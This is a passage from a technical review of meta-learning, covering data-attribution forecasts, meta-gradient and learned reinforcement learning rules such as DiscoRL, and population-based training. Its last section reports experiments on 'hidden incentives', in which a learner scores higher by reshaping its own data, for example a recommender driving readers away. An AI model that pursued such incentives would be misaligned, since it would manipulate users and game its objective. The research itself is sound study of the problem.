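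The researchers then capped the size of the running gradient during the backward sweep. They exactly repeated the training of a run in which 25.3 per cent of the scores had not been finite, and with the cap, every score was finite. But the capped scores hardly predicted retraining, with an LDS of 0.217 on one seed and 0.168 on another. Each figure comes from only 12 removed subsets, so neither differs significantly from zero, and either is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.7. Agreement as close as in the original MAGIC tests is still very unlikely.

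Capping keeps the scores finite, but it also means they are no longer the derivative of the training run. Each time the cap shrinks the running gradient, it shrinks the scores of all earlier blocks by the same factor and leaves the scores of later blocks unchanged.

A larger constant inside Adam's square root did not fix this either. With the constant at $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$, the model solved none of the 200 problems. No setting that Lee and colleagues tried let the model learn arithmetic while keeping the scores stable over the full run.

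### Short windows

MAGIC worked much better on short windows. Each window starts from a saved checkpoint, continues training on new blocks, and measures only the effect of those blocks on the loss at the window's end. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues used windows of 100 steps, eight test problems and 48 retrainings, each with 1 per cent of the blocks removed:

| Stage of learning | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
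|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

All four windows come from the same run, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

The researchers also tried a simpler, myopic score, the dot product of a block's gradient and the test-loss gradient at the start of the window. Its LDS was between $-0.08$ and 0.21 over six windows, while MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99 on the same retrained models. The myopic score did not predict the effect of removing blocks, although it looked plausible because it rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. Some of its error may come from using gradients from the start of the window for blocks that the model saw up to 100 steps later.

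Results for the smaller model depended heavily on the settings:

| Blocks per step | Steps in window | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

Window length and batch size varied together across these experiments, because a smaller batch needs more steps to get through the same data. A window with only 64 blocks per step scored 0.08, but it isn't clear whether the small batch or the larger number of steps caused the low score. Lee and colleagues did not run a 100-step window with 512 blocks per step, which would help separate the two effects. The three rows with 256 blocks per step suggest that length matters, though the longer windows also processed more data.

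Overflow cannot explain the score of $-0.08$. At the growth rate measured in the full run, the gradient would grow only five- to sevenfold over 400 steps. The gradient can therefore be finite, exact and moderate in size, yet fail to predict what happens when a block is missing.

MAGIC gave accurate forecasts through all 600 steps of the original image-classifier run, so the number of steps isn't the only thing that matters either. According to *Limitations* in the documentation for Bergson, the software that Lee and colleagues used, MAGIC relies on training that responds smoothly to changes in the data weights. The classifier's training routine was designed for smoothness, which probably explains much of the difference.

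### Sources of error

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors in such forecasts into three kinds. Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. Algorithmic errors come from approximations, including the straight-line forecast. System errors come from rounding and small differences between repeated computations on graphics processors, and were relatively small in the paper's experiments.

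The researchers studied a family of approximate methods that did not include MAGIC. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, even when the model was trained with AdamW. To check a forecast, the researchers left one example out of one update, finished the run, and measured the change in validation loss. Correcting the formula for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes from 0.37 to 0.73 for a GPT-2 model and from 0.12 to 0.51 for a small image classifier, both at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

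MAGIC differentiates the actual optimiser's updates, so it already includes this correction. The correction therefore cannot fix the full-run scores of Lee and colleagues, and the straight-line approximation is more likely to be why those scores failed. Deng and colleagues found that the error left after the correction grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example. For one small MNIST network, the corrected forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but only 0.21 at $10^{-3}$. Forecasts for examples near the end of the run were almost perfect at every learning rate they tried.

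Forecasts get worse over longer horizons in both studies, but the numbers differ. Deng and colleagues used only runs of fewer than 100 steps for these tests, so their correlation of 0.21 comes from a run no longer than the windows in which MAGIC scored 0.86 or more. Their formula approximates the Hessian, and in the language models it follows only a small random selection of the weights. MAGIC takes neither shortcut, so the shortcuts may cause some of the error that Deng and colleagues attribute to the straight-line forecast. Their experiments also can't confirm why forecasts fail over 30,000 steps.

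Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate each forecast's error without retraining. On two small MNIST networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so they could help identify unreliable scores.

They also varied the horizon $K$ when selecting data during training. At each step, the method scored each candidate example by its forecast effect on validation loss $K$ steps later and trained on the best ones. Of the four horizons they tried, the best was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. A short horizon misses later effects, as Wu and colleagues found with learning rates, but a long one adds forecasting error.

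Selecting data this way matched or beat scoring the examples over a complete run and then training a new model on the best ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this to error that accumulates over the longer horizon. But training a new model also has the disadvantage of using scores from a different run.

### Applying scores to a new run

Lee and colleagues measured how well scores carry over from one run to another. They scored identical blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimiser or the constant in Adam's square root. The rank correlations between these scores ranged from $-0.01$ to 0.09. Between runs with different seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5 per cent of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

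Scores that predict retraining within one run can fail in another because a block's effect depends on the model's weights when it trains on the block and on every later update. A different seed or optimiser changes both. Fixing all the random choices makes accurate predictions possible, but the scores then reflect everything specific to that run.

A simple model shows how little one run might reveal about the next. Suppose each score is the sum of a part common to all runs and an unrelated part specific to one run. If scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05, the common part accounts for 5 per cent of the variance, and the scores from one run have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22$ with it. Averaging the scores over $n$ runs raises this to

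$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\,n}{1+0.05\,(n-1)}},$$

which reaches 0.9 at about 80 runs. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over seeds for anyone who wants to know how a training procedure behaves in general. With correlations this low, it would take a great deal of compute.

The scores an outer loop computes on one run must still be useful on the next. Fixing the seed may not ensure this, because changing the data weights also changes the path of training. Still, metagradient descent improved models over several rounds of retraining, and the data weights that Driss and colleagues learned on a small model also improved larger ones.

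The common part may be larger for some kinds of data, which would reconcile these results. A wrong label probably does harm in most runs, whereas a model learns nearly the same thing from two blocks of arithmetic in the same format, so their ranking may depend mostly on the details of the run. A weak common signal can also help an outer loop that adjusts hundreds of thousands of weights at once, since many small improvements add up. Lee and colleagues did not test this by reweighting individual blocks and retraining.

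Some patterns for whole formats did hold across runs. When the skill was first appearing in the larger model, worked examples and isolated facts were two to three times as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks as in the data overall, and about equally over-represented among the most harmful 5 per cent. The average score for each format was small and changed sign between windows, so it didn't consistently indicate whether to add more of that format.

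To measure each format's overall value, the researchers continued training from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, removing one arithmetic format at a time. They repeated each test with three seeds and compared it with removing the same number of random blocks:

| Removed from training | Problems solved, average of three seeds |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 of 200 |
| Explanations in words | 144 of 200 |
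| Code | 139 of 200 |
| Isolated facts | 126 of 200 |
| Worked examples | 0 of 200 |

The formats whose removal did the most damage were also the most over-represented among the helpful blocks. Two rankings of four formats would match exactly by chance one time in 24. Worked examples also use the same layout as the test problems, so removing them may have reduced the model's practice with the answer format as well as with arithmetic.

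## Reinforcement learning rules tuned by meta-gradient

A reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards after the discount factor $\gamma$ has shrunk the later ones. A second parameter, $\lambda$, determines how much the algorithm relies on observed rewards rather than the agent's own estimate of future rewards, called its value function. Engineers usually fix both parameters by hand, although the best values can change as the agent learns.

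### Adjusting the return during training

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, treated $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ as meta-parameters and adjusted them while the agent was learning. Write $w$ for the agent's weights, $\eta$ for the meta-parameters and $\tau$ for a stretch of recorded experience. An update has the form

$$w' = w + f(\tau, w, \eta).$$

The outer loop then measures how well the new weights do on the next stretch of experience, $\tau'$. To adjust $\eta$, it needs the derivative of the new weights with respect to $\eta$, which follows the recursion

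$$\frac{dw'}{d\eta} = \Big(I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\Big)\frac{dw}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \eta}.$$

This is forward mode, with $I + \partial f/\partial w$ as the per-step factor. That matrix is too large to compute for a deep network, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a single number $\mu$ between 0 and 1. With $z$ as the approximate derivative, $J'$ as the outer loss and $\beta$ as the outer learning rate, the method is

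$$z' = \mu z + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \eta}, \qquad \Delta\eta = -\beta\,\frac{\partial J'}{\partial w'}\,z'.$$

Suppose an agent values a state at 0, receives a reward of 1 there and moves to a state it values at 5. With $\lambda = 0$, the target for the first state is $1 + 5\gamma$, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way to that target. Raising $\gamma$ by 0.01 raises the new estimate by 0.005, so $\partial f/\partial\gamma = 0.5$. If the estimate still looks too low on the next stretch of experience, the outer loop raises $\gamma$.

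If the second state keeps its value of 5, the exact derivative grows to $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95$ after another update and eventually approaches 5. With $\mu = 0$, the estimate stays at 0.5, a tenth of the long-run effect. Xu and colleagues used $\mu = 0$ in their Atari experiments, so each adjustment of $\gamma$ accounted for only one update.

The outer loss uses fixed reference values, $\gamma'$ and $\lambda'$. If it used the $\gamma$ that the outer loop adjusts, the outer loop could improve its score by changing how returns are calculated. In a game with only positive rewards, for example, a higher $\gamma$ makes every return larger.

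The researchers tested the method on 57 Atari games with IMPALA, an agent that learns a policy and a value function together. The table gives median scores as percentages of human performance, for test episodes that began from positions in human play:

| Adjusted by the outer loop | $\gamma$ or $\gamma'$ = 0.99 | $\gamma$ or $\gamma'$ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144% | 212% |
| $\lambda$ | 157% | 214% |
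| $\gamma$ | 233% | 268% |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 222% | 293% |

Adjusting $\gamma$ by meta-gradient helped in both columns, but just raising a fixed $\gamma$ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 gained 68 points. The reference value still had to be chosen well. Adjusting $\lambda$ alone helped little and slightly lowered the scores when episodes began in the game's usual way.

Changing the return during training also makes the agent's value estimates outdated, because they predict the old return. The agent therefore received the current $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ as inputs. Removing this input from the version that adjusted $\gamma$ with a reference of 0.995 lowered its score from 268 to 183 per cent, below the 212 per cent of the agent with a fixed $\gamma$.

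### Why one update ahead is still short-sighted

This training signal captures $\eta$'s effect through only one update, even with a discount factor near one. Xu and colleagues note that the outer loss could use a discount factor high enough to span many episodes. The loss would then count rewards from much later in the agent's play, but it would still not credit $\eta$ for making later updates more effective.

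Short windows harm exploration most. Suppose a meta-parameter controls how often the agent tries unfamiliar actions. Raising it usually lowers the return straight after the next update, and the benefit comes only if the agent finds a new source of reward and then learns to exploit it over many updates. A signal measured after one update therefore tends to reduce exploration, for the same reason that short windows favour low learning rates.

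*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that methods for tuning an agent within a single lifetime usually differentiate through one update, though some that use several perform better. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) holds the meta-parameters fixed for several updates and differentiates through all of those updates. Its meta-parameters are the weights of a neural network that produces the agent's learning targets, so the outer loop can change much more than a discount factor. But each additional update adds computation and makes the gradient less stable.

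### Bootstrapped targets

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, obtained information about later updates without differentiating through them. Their method works as follows:

1. Update the learner $K$ times with the current meta-parameters, keeping what is needed to differentiate through these updates. Call the resulting weights $w_K$.
2. Continue for $L-1$ more updates, then take one ordinary gradient step on the learner's loss. Call the result the target, $\tilde w$.
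3. Treat $\tilde w$ as a constant, and adjust the meta-parameters so that the first $K$ updates end closer to it.

If $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, or between the outputs they produce, the outer update is

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \beta\,\nabla_\eta\, d\big(\tilde w,\, w_K(\eta)\big).$$

The extra $L$ steps are ordinary training steps, with no backpropagation through them. The meta-gradient contains a product of $K$ per-step factors however far away the target is, so the extra steps cannot make that product explode. The ordinary meta-gradient is a special case in which $d$ is the squared distance and the target is half a gradient step beyond $w_K$.

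The two-direction problem from the discussion of short windows shows how a distant target can reverse the signal. It has a noisy steep direction (curvature 1) and a noise-free shallow one (curvature 0.01). The meta-parameter is the learning rate, set to 0.1. This time the steep weight starts at its minimum, and the shallow one again starts 10 away from its own. The derivative of the expected loss after one update is $0.100 - 0.010 = +0.090$, so the meta-gradient lowers the rate. Raising it would add more loss through noise in the steep direction than it would remove through progress in the shallow one.

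With $K = 1$, squared distance between weights and a final gradient step at the same rate, the expected bootstrapped gradient depends on $L$:

| Extra updates ($L$) | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.130 | −0.020 | +0.110 |
| 100 | +0.200 | −0.190 | +0.010 |
| 200 | +0.200 | −0.362 | −0.162 |

At $L = 200$ the gradient correctly points towards a higher rate. In the target, the shallow weight keeps moving towards its minimum while the steep weight has no further to move, so a distant target puts more emphasis on slow, steady progress.

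This reversal also depends on the measure of distance. If $d$ weighted each direction by its curvature, as the loss does, the shallow direction's contribution would be a hundred times smaller and the total would be positive for every $L$. Flennerhag and colleagues treat the choice of $d$ as a separate way to improve the outer loop. For agents, they often compare the action probabilities that the two sets of weights produce, because very different weights can produce nearly the same behaviour.

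The method assumes that the target is worth reaching sooner. If the current update rule leads to a poor minimum, moving towards the target gets the learner to that minimum faster. The method treats the target as a constant, so its gradient does not reflect whether different meta-parameters would have led to a better target. The method can extend the horizon, but it gives less information than an exact derivative through all $K+L$ updates.

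Flennerhag and colleagues prove that small outer steps improve the loss after $K$ updates if the target lies in a suitable descent direction. The proof assumes exact gradients without sampling noise, and it doesn't guarantee better performance after $K+L$ updates. A more distant target carries more information about later learning, but it may not lie in a direction that improves the current loss.

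A learner could also reduce its distance to the target by settling where further updates change nothing. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) tested for this when using bootstrapped targets to find starting weights for networks that each store one signal, such as an image. The target kept outperforming the learner, so the learner had not settled in this way. Bootstrapping also improved results when the outer loop already covered every update used at test time, so some of its benefit can come from more stable training rather than a longer horizon.

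Flennerhag and colleagues reported the best Atari results at the time for agents that do not learn a model of the game. They also used bootstrapping to learn how often a Q-learning agent should explore. A signal that looks only one update ahead handles this kind of setting badly.

### DiscoRL

An outer loop can learn the whole update rule instead of a few of its settings. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether a learned rule could replace even basic ideas such as the value function. Its rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), determined what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, applied this approach on a much larger scale.

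A DiscoRL agent outputs action probabilities, a value estimate and additional predictions that initially have no meaning. The *meta-network*, a neural network shared by all agents, takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the action probabilities and the additional predictions. An ordinary gradient step then moves the agent's outputs towards these targets.

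The meta-network never reads the game's images directly, so the same rule can train agents with different inputs, numbers of actions and architectures. At first its weights are random, and so are its targets. The outer loop, which the developers call *discovery*, improves it as follows:

1. Many agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, using the targets from the shared meta-network.
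2. After some updates, the outer loop estimates from the agents' experience how a change in each agent's weights would affect its return.
3. It backpropagates this estimate through the agents' updates to find how a change in the meta-network would have affected their weights.
4. It combines the results from all the agents and updates the meta-network.

For one agent with weights $w$ and expected return $J$, the meta-gradient is the product

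$$\nabla_\eta J = \Big(\frac{dw}{d\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_w J,$$

where $\eta$ now stands for the meta-network's weights. The second factor is an ordinary policy gradient. The first contains the look-ahead, and according to the *Nature* paper it covers a sliding window of 20 agent updates.

Twenty updates are a tiny part of an agent's lifetime. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), which repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale, gives the original lifetimes as 20 to 200 million environment steps. Each update in the small version used 280 new steps. At that rate, even the shortest lifetime would contain about 71,000 updates.

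The outer loop still gets information about late training because it replaces agents at the end of their lifetimes, so agents of different ages can be present at once. ELO's resume buffer does something similar for learned optimisers. The rule can therefore learn what helps both new and experienced agents, but a short window gives it no credit for helping a new agent in ways whose benefits appear only much later.

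### Stability, compute and scores

A short window limits how large a gradient can grow, but gradients from different games can still differ greatly in size. In the small version, Gaspard capped each agent's meta-gradient at a length of 1, ran Adam separately for each agent and averaged the resulting updates. If one game consistently produces a gradient of 100 and another a gradient of −0.1 for the same weight of the meta-network, the first game would almost entirely determine a plain average, but Adam's rescaling gives the two games about equal influence.

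Memory was also a constraint, so Oh and colleagues used recursive checkpointing, which recomputes old states much as REPLAY does, and moved parameters out of the processors' memory when they were not needed. They also combined forward- and reverse-mode differentiation to calculate the meta-gradient. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) reports that this combination reduced memory use by up to a factor of 10 and running time by up to 25 per cent.

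The two main rules were Disco57, discovered on 57 Atari games, and Disco103, discovered on those games plus two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Gaspard reports that discovering Disco103 used 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best version after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion steps in total.

The *Nature* paper reports an interquartile mean of 13.86 for Disco57 on Atari. This is the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The agents started from scratch, but the rule that trained them was tuned on the same 57 games. The score therefore measures how good a rule can become for games it was tuned on, and is only weak evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

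Disco57 was tested on ProcGen and DMLab-30, which were not used to discover it. Both were used to discover Disco103, so its tests on unseen environments were Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). Oh and colleagues report that their rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks. The rules performed better when they were discovered on more, and more varied, environments. They also worked for agents that were larger and trained on more data than those used in discovery.

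Some of the predictions came to carry information about large rewards a moderate time ahead and about how random the agent's future actions would be. No one specified these quantities. They presumably emerged in the outer loop because predicting them helped agents learn.

### Independent tests

Since its release, other researchers have tested Disco103 on small problems, with mixed results. Gaspard trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks and compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard hand-designed form of Q-learning. Disco103 had the higher average score on the Atari games Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389). DQN did better on Breakout, Space Invaders and two simple control tasks. These agents read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen and were much smaller than those used in discovery, so the comparison measures how well Disco103 transfers to an unusual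 setting, not its best performance.

Gaspard's own rule came from 16 randomly generated games and about 616 GPU-hours of discovery. Agents trained with it outperformed those trained with the untrained rule on all 26 test games, including the six human-designed ones. The discovered rule trailed DQN on all six human-designed games, and results varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three agents scored 271 to 284, close to DQN's average of 297, while the other two scored 19 and 34. The discovery procedure can improve a random rule with modest compute, but one run isn't enough to tell how reliably it does so.

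Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined how Disco103 uses its memory. The rule contains a recurrent network whose state carries over from one agent update to the next, so its targets can depend on the agent's training so far. Luo multiplied all rewards in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, by a constant. The rule trained good agents for multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000 with its memory intact, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo reset the memory after every update.

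In another test, Luo reversed the effects of the agent's actions partway through training. When both agents stored the same amount of experience, DQN's average score after the change was 0.090 higher than Disco103's. Disco103 had led by 0.516 when the amounts differed and much of DQN's stored experience came from before the change, so that lead came from how the agents stored data rather than from a better learning rule.

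On DeepSea, a task designed to test exploration, Disco103 reliably solved problems up to the same depth as the hand-designed algorithms DQN and A2C. Discovery gave the rule no exploration advantage here. A short look-ahead window could explain this, but the test doesn't establish the cause.

### Evolution and language models as alternatives

An outer loop can also search for learning rules without differentiating through any updates. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several approaches. In one, evolution strategies or meta-gradients trained a neural network to act as part of the learning algorithm. In another, the language model o3-mini proposed algorithms as code, then suggested improvements based on how well they performed.

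| Part of the algorithm | How the neural version was trained | Results of language-model proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large policy changes | Evolution strategies | Worse on the training environments, best on new ones |
| Optimiser with few inputs | Evolution strategies | Best on both |
| Optimiser with many inputs, no memory | Evolution strategies | Failed |
| Optimiser with many inputs and memory | Evolution strategies | Better on new environments |
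| Whole update rule (LPG) | Meta-gradients | Not tested |

The language model did best when the inputs were few and familiar and it could start from a good existing algorithm. Its best optimiser in the fourth row was very similar to Adam, its starting point. The proposed optimisers also used a learning rate tuned for each test environment, an advantage the neural versions lacked. Language-model proposals needed far fewer trial runs, because the search evaluated only a few algorithms.

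LPG is the only rule in the study trained with meta-gradients. Goldie and colleagues did not test language-model proposals for LPG because its predictions are so unusual that the model had no suitable algorithm to start from. Their results therefore do not show whether language models do better than meta-gradients on the same problem. They also trained each neural rule only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

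*Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) provides more direct evidence for evolution strategies. It used them to train LPG and compared this with the original meta-gradient method. Goldie and colleagues cite the paper as showing that evolution often finds better algorithms. The paper also gave the rule information about how much of the agent's lifetime remained, which improved performance over a range of training lengths. A rule with this information can encourage exploration early and reward collection near the end. A short differentiated window is poorly suited to learning such a schedule, because most of the benefit falls outside the window.

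Evolution strategies become noisier as the number of meta-parameters grows, which favours meta-gradients for large rules. LPG has about 200,000 weights, compared with about 1,000 for the learned optimiser with many inputs. But DiscoRL's developers have not published a comparison with evolution strategies at the same scale and compute, so its success doesn't show which method is better for large rules.

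*RLDISCOVER* (2026) used language models to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms and reported a median improvement of 39.8 per cent over its own version of SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, across 17 tasks. Some of the largest gains were unreliable. On a robotic pushing task, for example, the average return rose from 5 to 1,825, with a standard deviation of 1,875. SAC is hand-designed, so the comparison doesn't show that the evolved algorithms are better than rules learned by meta-gradient.

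### What receives the credit

As with learned optimisers, the look-ahead credit in these reinforcement learning methods goes to the learning rule. Xu and colleagues assign it to $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and DiscoRL assigns it to the meta-network's weights. The agent's own weights receive no direct credit for making its later updates more effective, unlike the starting weights in MAML or the weights of agents that differentiate through other agents' learning.

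The outer loop can still affect the agent indirectly. If predictions of a certain kind make the next few updates more productive, the outer loop can train the meta-network to set targets that encourage them. The agent then acquires a property that helps its later learning, although its own gradient step only reduces the distance to the current targets. Once discovery ends, the meta-network stays fixed, and new agents learn without an outer loop.

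The outer objective is the return that agents earn in the discovery environments, so it rewards fast learning, exploration or accurate prediction only where these raise the return within the window. It doesn't require the rule to be understandable, or to work at reward scales that didn't occur during discovery.

The derivative also leaves out the effect of the agent's new behaviour on the data for its later updates. The equations of Xu and colleagues account for how an update changes the agent's weights, and the outer loss accounts for how the new weights change its return, but the experience $\tau$ is treated as a fixed record. A rule that leads an agent to collect more informative experience therefore gets no credit for doing so through this derivative. Evolution strategies applied to complete lifetimes include this effect because they compare the returns that agents actually earned.

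## Outer loops that reveal hidden incentives

An outer loop that compares learners by their results also counts the effects they had on their own later data. This helps when the effect is better exploration, but is a problem when a learner can score higher by making its own task easier. Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding an outer loop changes what a learner does while its own loss or reward stays the same. Their 2020 experiments are early and very small. Most involve learners with one or two parameters, and the largest is a simulated news recommender.

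### How a learner changes its own data

Suppose a system trained on summer data to predict car crashes is then used on snowy winter roads. Its data shift, but the system did not cause the change. If its warnings make drivers brake, crashes become rarer in its later data. This shift is auto-induced, and it is also the effect the designers wanted.

A news recommender can make its readers easier to predict in two ways. It can change who uses the service, for instance by showing inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away. It can also change how the same readers respond, because seeing a topic often makes them more interested in it.

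The incentive to drive readers away is *present* if some readers are easier to predict than others. Ordinary training on clicks hides it, but an outer loop that compares recommenders after weeks of use could *reveal* it. The recommender might still not *pursue* it, because the network is too small to learn which articles drive people away or because another way of improving accuracy works better.

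A recommender that does not change its readers is therefore poor evidence that the incentive is hidden. To address this, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

### Population-based training

Their main outer loop was population-based training, or PBT, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced as a way to tune settings such as the learning rate during a single round of training. In the version used for the unit tests, it works as follows:

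1. Train many learners in parallel for $T$ inner steps, called the interval.
2. Score every learner.
3. Replace the lowest-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the highest-scoring 20 per cent, including both weights and settings.
4. Change the settings slightly at random and train for another interval.

The score doesn't have to be differentiable, and it can differ from the inner loss. Jaderberg and colleagues selected translation models directly on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while the models learned by gradient descent on another objective.

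Unlike many tuning methods, which choose only the settings, population-based training (PBT) also copies weights many times in one run, so it can spread a behaviour through the population directly. If one learner happens to behave in a way that raises later scores, its weights can survive even though no inner gradient step favoured them.

### A worse guess that makes the next task easier

In the prediction test, the learner has no inputs. At each step it outputs two numbers, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, as guesses for two random targets,

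$$y_1\sim\mathcal N(0,\,s_t\,\sigma^2),\qquad y_2\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The hidden state $s_t$ is 0 or 1, and the second guess determines what it will be at the next step:

$$s_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\hat y_2>0.5,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the mean squared error. Both targets average zero in either state, so guessing zero for both minimises the current loss. But a second guess above 0.5 removes all the randomness from the next $y_1$.

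If the learner guesses $(0,m)$, its total expected squared error is $s_t\sigma^2+1+m^2$. Raising $m$ from 0 to just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from the error at the next step. With $\sigma=1$, a learner that always guesses just over 0.5 has a total squared error of 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for one that always guesses zero. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't account for the reduction at the next step, and on average it pulls the second guess back towards zero. A learner fails the test to the extent that its second guess stays above 0.5.

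### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second unit test is the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Write $C$ for cooperate, $D$ for defect, and $I(\cdot)$ for a function that is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t=I(a_{t-1}=C)-\tfrac12\,I(a_t=C)-\tfrac12,$$

which gives these values:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
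|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −1/2, although defecting always pays more at the time.

The agent cannot observe its previous move, and its policy is a single number, the probability that it defects. It learns by REINFORCE, which samples actions and makes those followed by higher rewards more likely. The discount factor is zero, so the intended behaviour is defection, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails.

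Now suppose an outer loop adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over $T$ steps. Let $p$ be the probability of cooperating, and hold the move before the interval fixed. At the first step, $p$ affects only the cost of cooperating, so it contributes $-p/2$ to the expected reward. At each of the $T-1$ later steps, it contributes the same cost plus the benefit $p$ of having probably cooperated the step before, a net $+p/2$. The total reward therefore changes with $p$ at the rate

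$$-\tfrac12+\tfrac{T-1}{2}=\tfrac T2-1.$$

The rate is $-1/2$ at $T=1$, zero at $T=2$ and $+1/2$ at $T=3$, and it keeps rising with longer intervals. This kind of outer loop should favour defection when it covers one step, neither strategy at two steps, and cooperation at three or more.

Krueger and colleagues ran this experiment with REINFORCE in both the outer and inner loops. The agents behaved non-myopically only when $T$ was greater than 1, which fits the calculation. A run at exactly $T=2$ would test the calculation more sharply, but the published results don't include one.

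A positive rate doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the inner loop pushes towards defection at a rate of $-1/2$ on each of the $T$ steps. If both loops followed their expected gradients with the same learning rate, the pushes over an interval would add up to $-T/2+(T/2-1)=-1$, a net push towards defection at every $T$. For the net push to favour cooperation, the outer loop's learning rate has to be more than $T/(T-2)$ times the inner loop's. That factor is 3 at $T=3$ but only 1.25 at $T=10$, so a longer interval makes cooperation easier to sustain.

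The calculation also leaves out the state carried over from the previous interval. If the agent was already cooperating with probability $p$, it probably starts the interval from a cooperative move, which adds $p$ to the expected total. The rate then becomes $T/2$, which is positive even at $T=1$. REINFORCE omits this term because it credits only the actions inside the interval, and the earlier move is the same whichever action the agent now samples. PBT compares the scores of whole agents, so the carried-over state favours those that cooperated before.

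### Why selection favoured cooperation over a single step

Without an outer loop, gradient descent and REINFORCE passed the two tests almost every time, but with PBT, large populations and short intervals often led to failure. The researchers tried the dilemma with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. A larger population is more likely to contain an agent that happens to cooperate often, and shorter intervals let PBT copy that agent before the inner loop has taught it to defect.

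A longer horizon cannot explain this pattern, because shorter intervals made the failures more common. PBT also scored each agent only on the last step of the interval instead of adding up its rewards. Even at $T=1$, where the score was the reward from a single step, PBT led agents to cooperate.

Krueger and colleagues begin a worked example that helps to explain why. Five agents cooperate, with no inner loop, and $A_1$ suddenly switches to defection. After every step, PBT copies the best agent's policy onto the worst. The table continues the example until the population settles, breaking ties arbitrarily:

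| Step | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ to $A_5$ | Copy made afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, +0.5 | C, 0 | C, 0 | $A_1$ onto $A_2$ |
| 2 | D, −0.5 | D, +0.5 | C, 0 | $A_2$ onto $A_1$ |
| 3 | D, −0.5 | D, −0.5 | C, 0 | $A_3$ onto $A_1$ |
| 4 | C, −1 | D, −0.5 | C, 0 | $A_3$ onto $A_1$ |
| 5 | C, 0 | D, −0.5 | C, 0 | $A_3$ onto $A_2$ |
| 6 | C, 0 | C, −1 | C, 0 | $A_3$ onto $A_2$ |
| 7 | C, 0 | C, 0 | C, 0 | none needed |

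A defector outscores the cooperators for one step, long enough for defection to spread to one more agent. Both defectors then score below the cooperators because of their previous moves, and PBT removes them. Each score in the table covers only one step. PBT still favours cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated just before, so high rewards and cooperative policies tend to occur together.

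### Q-learning without an outer loop

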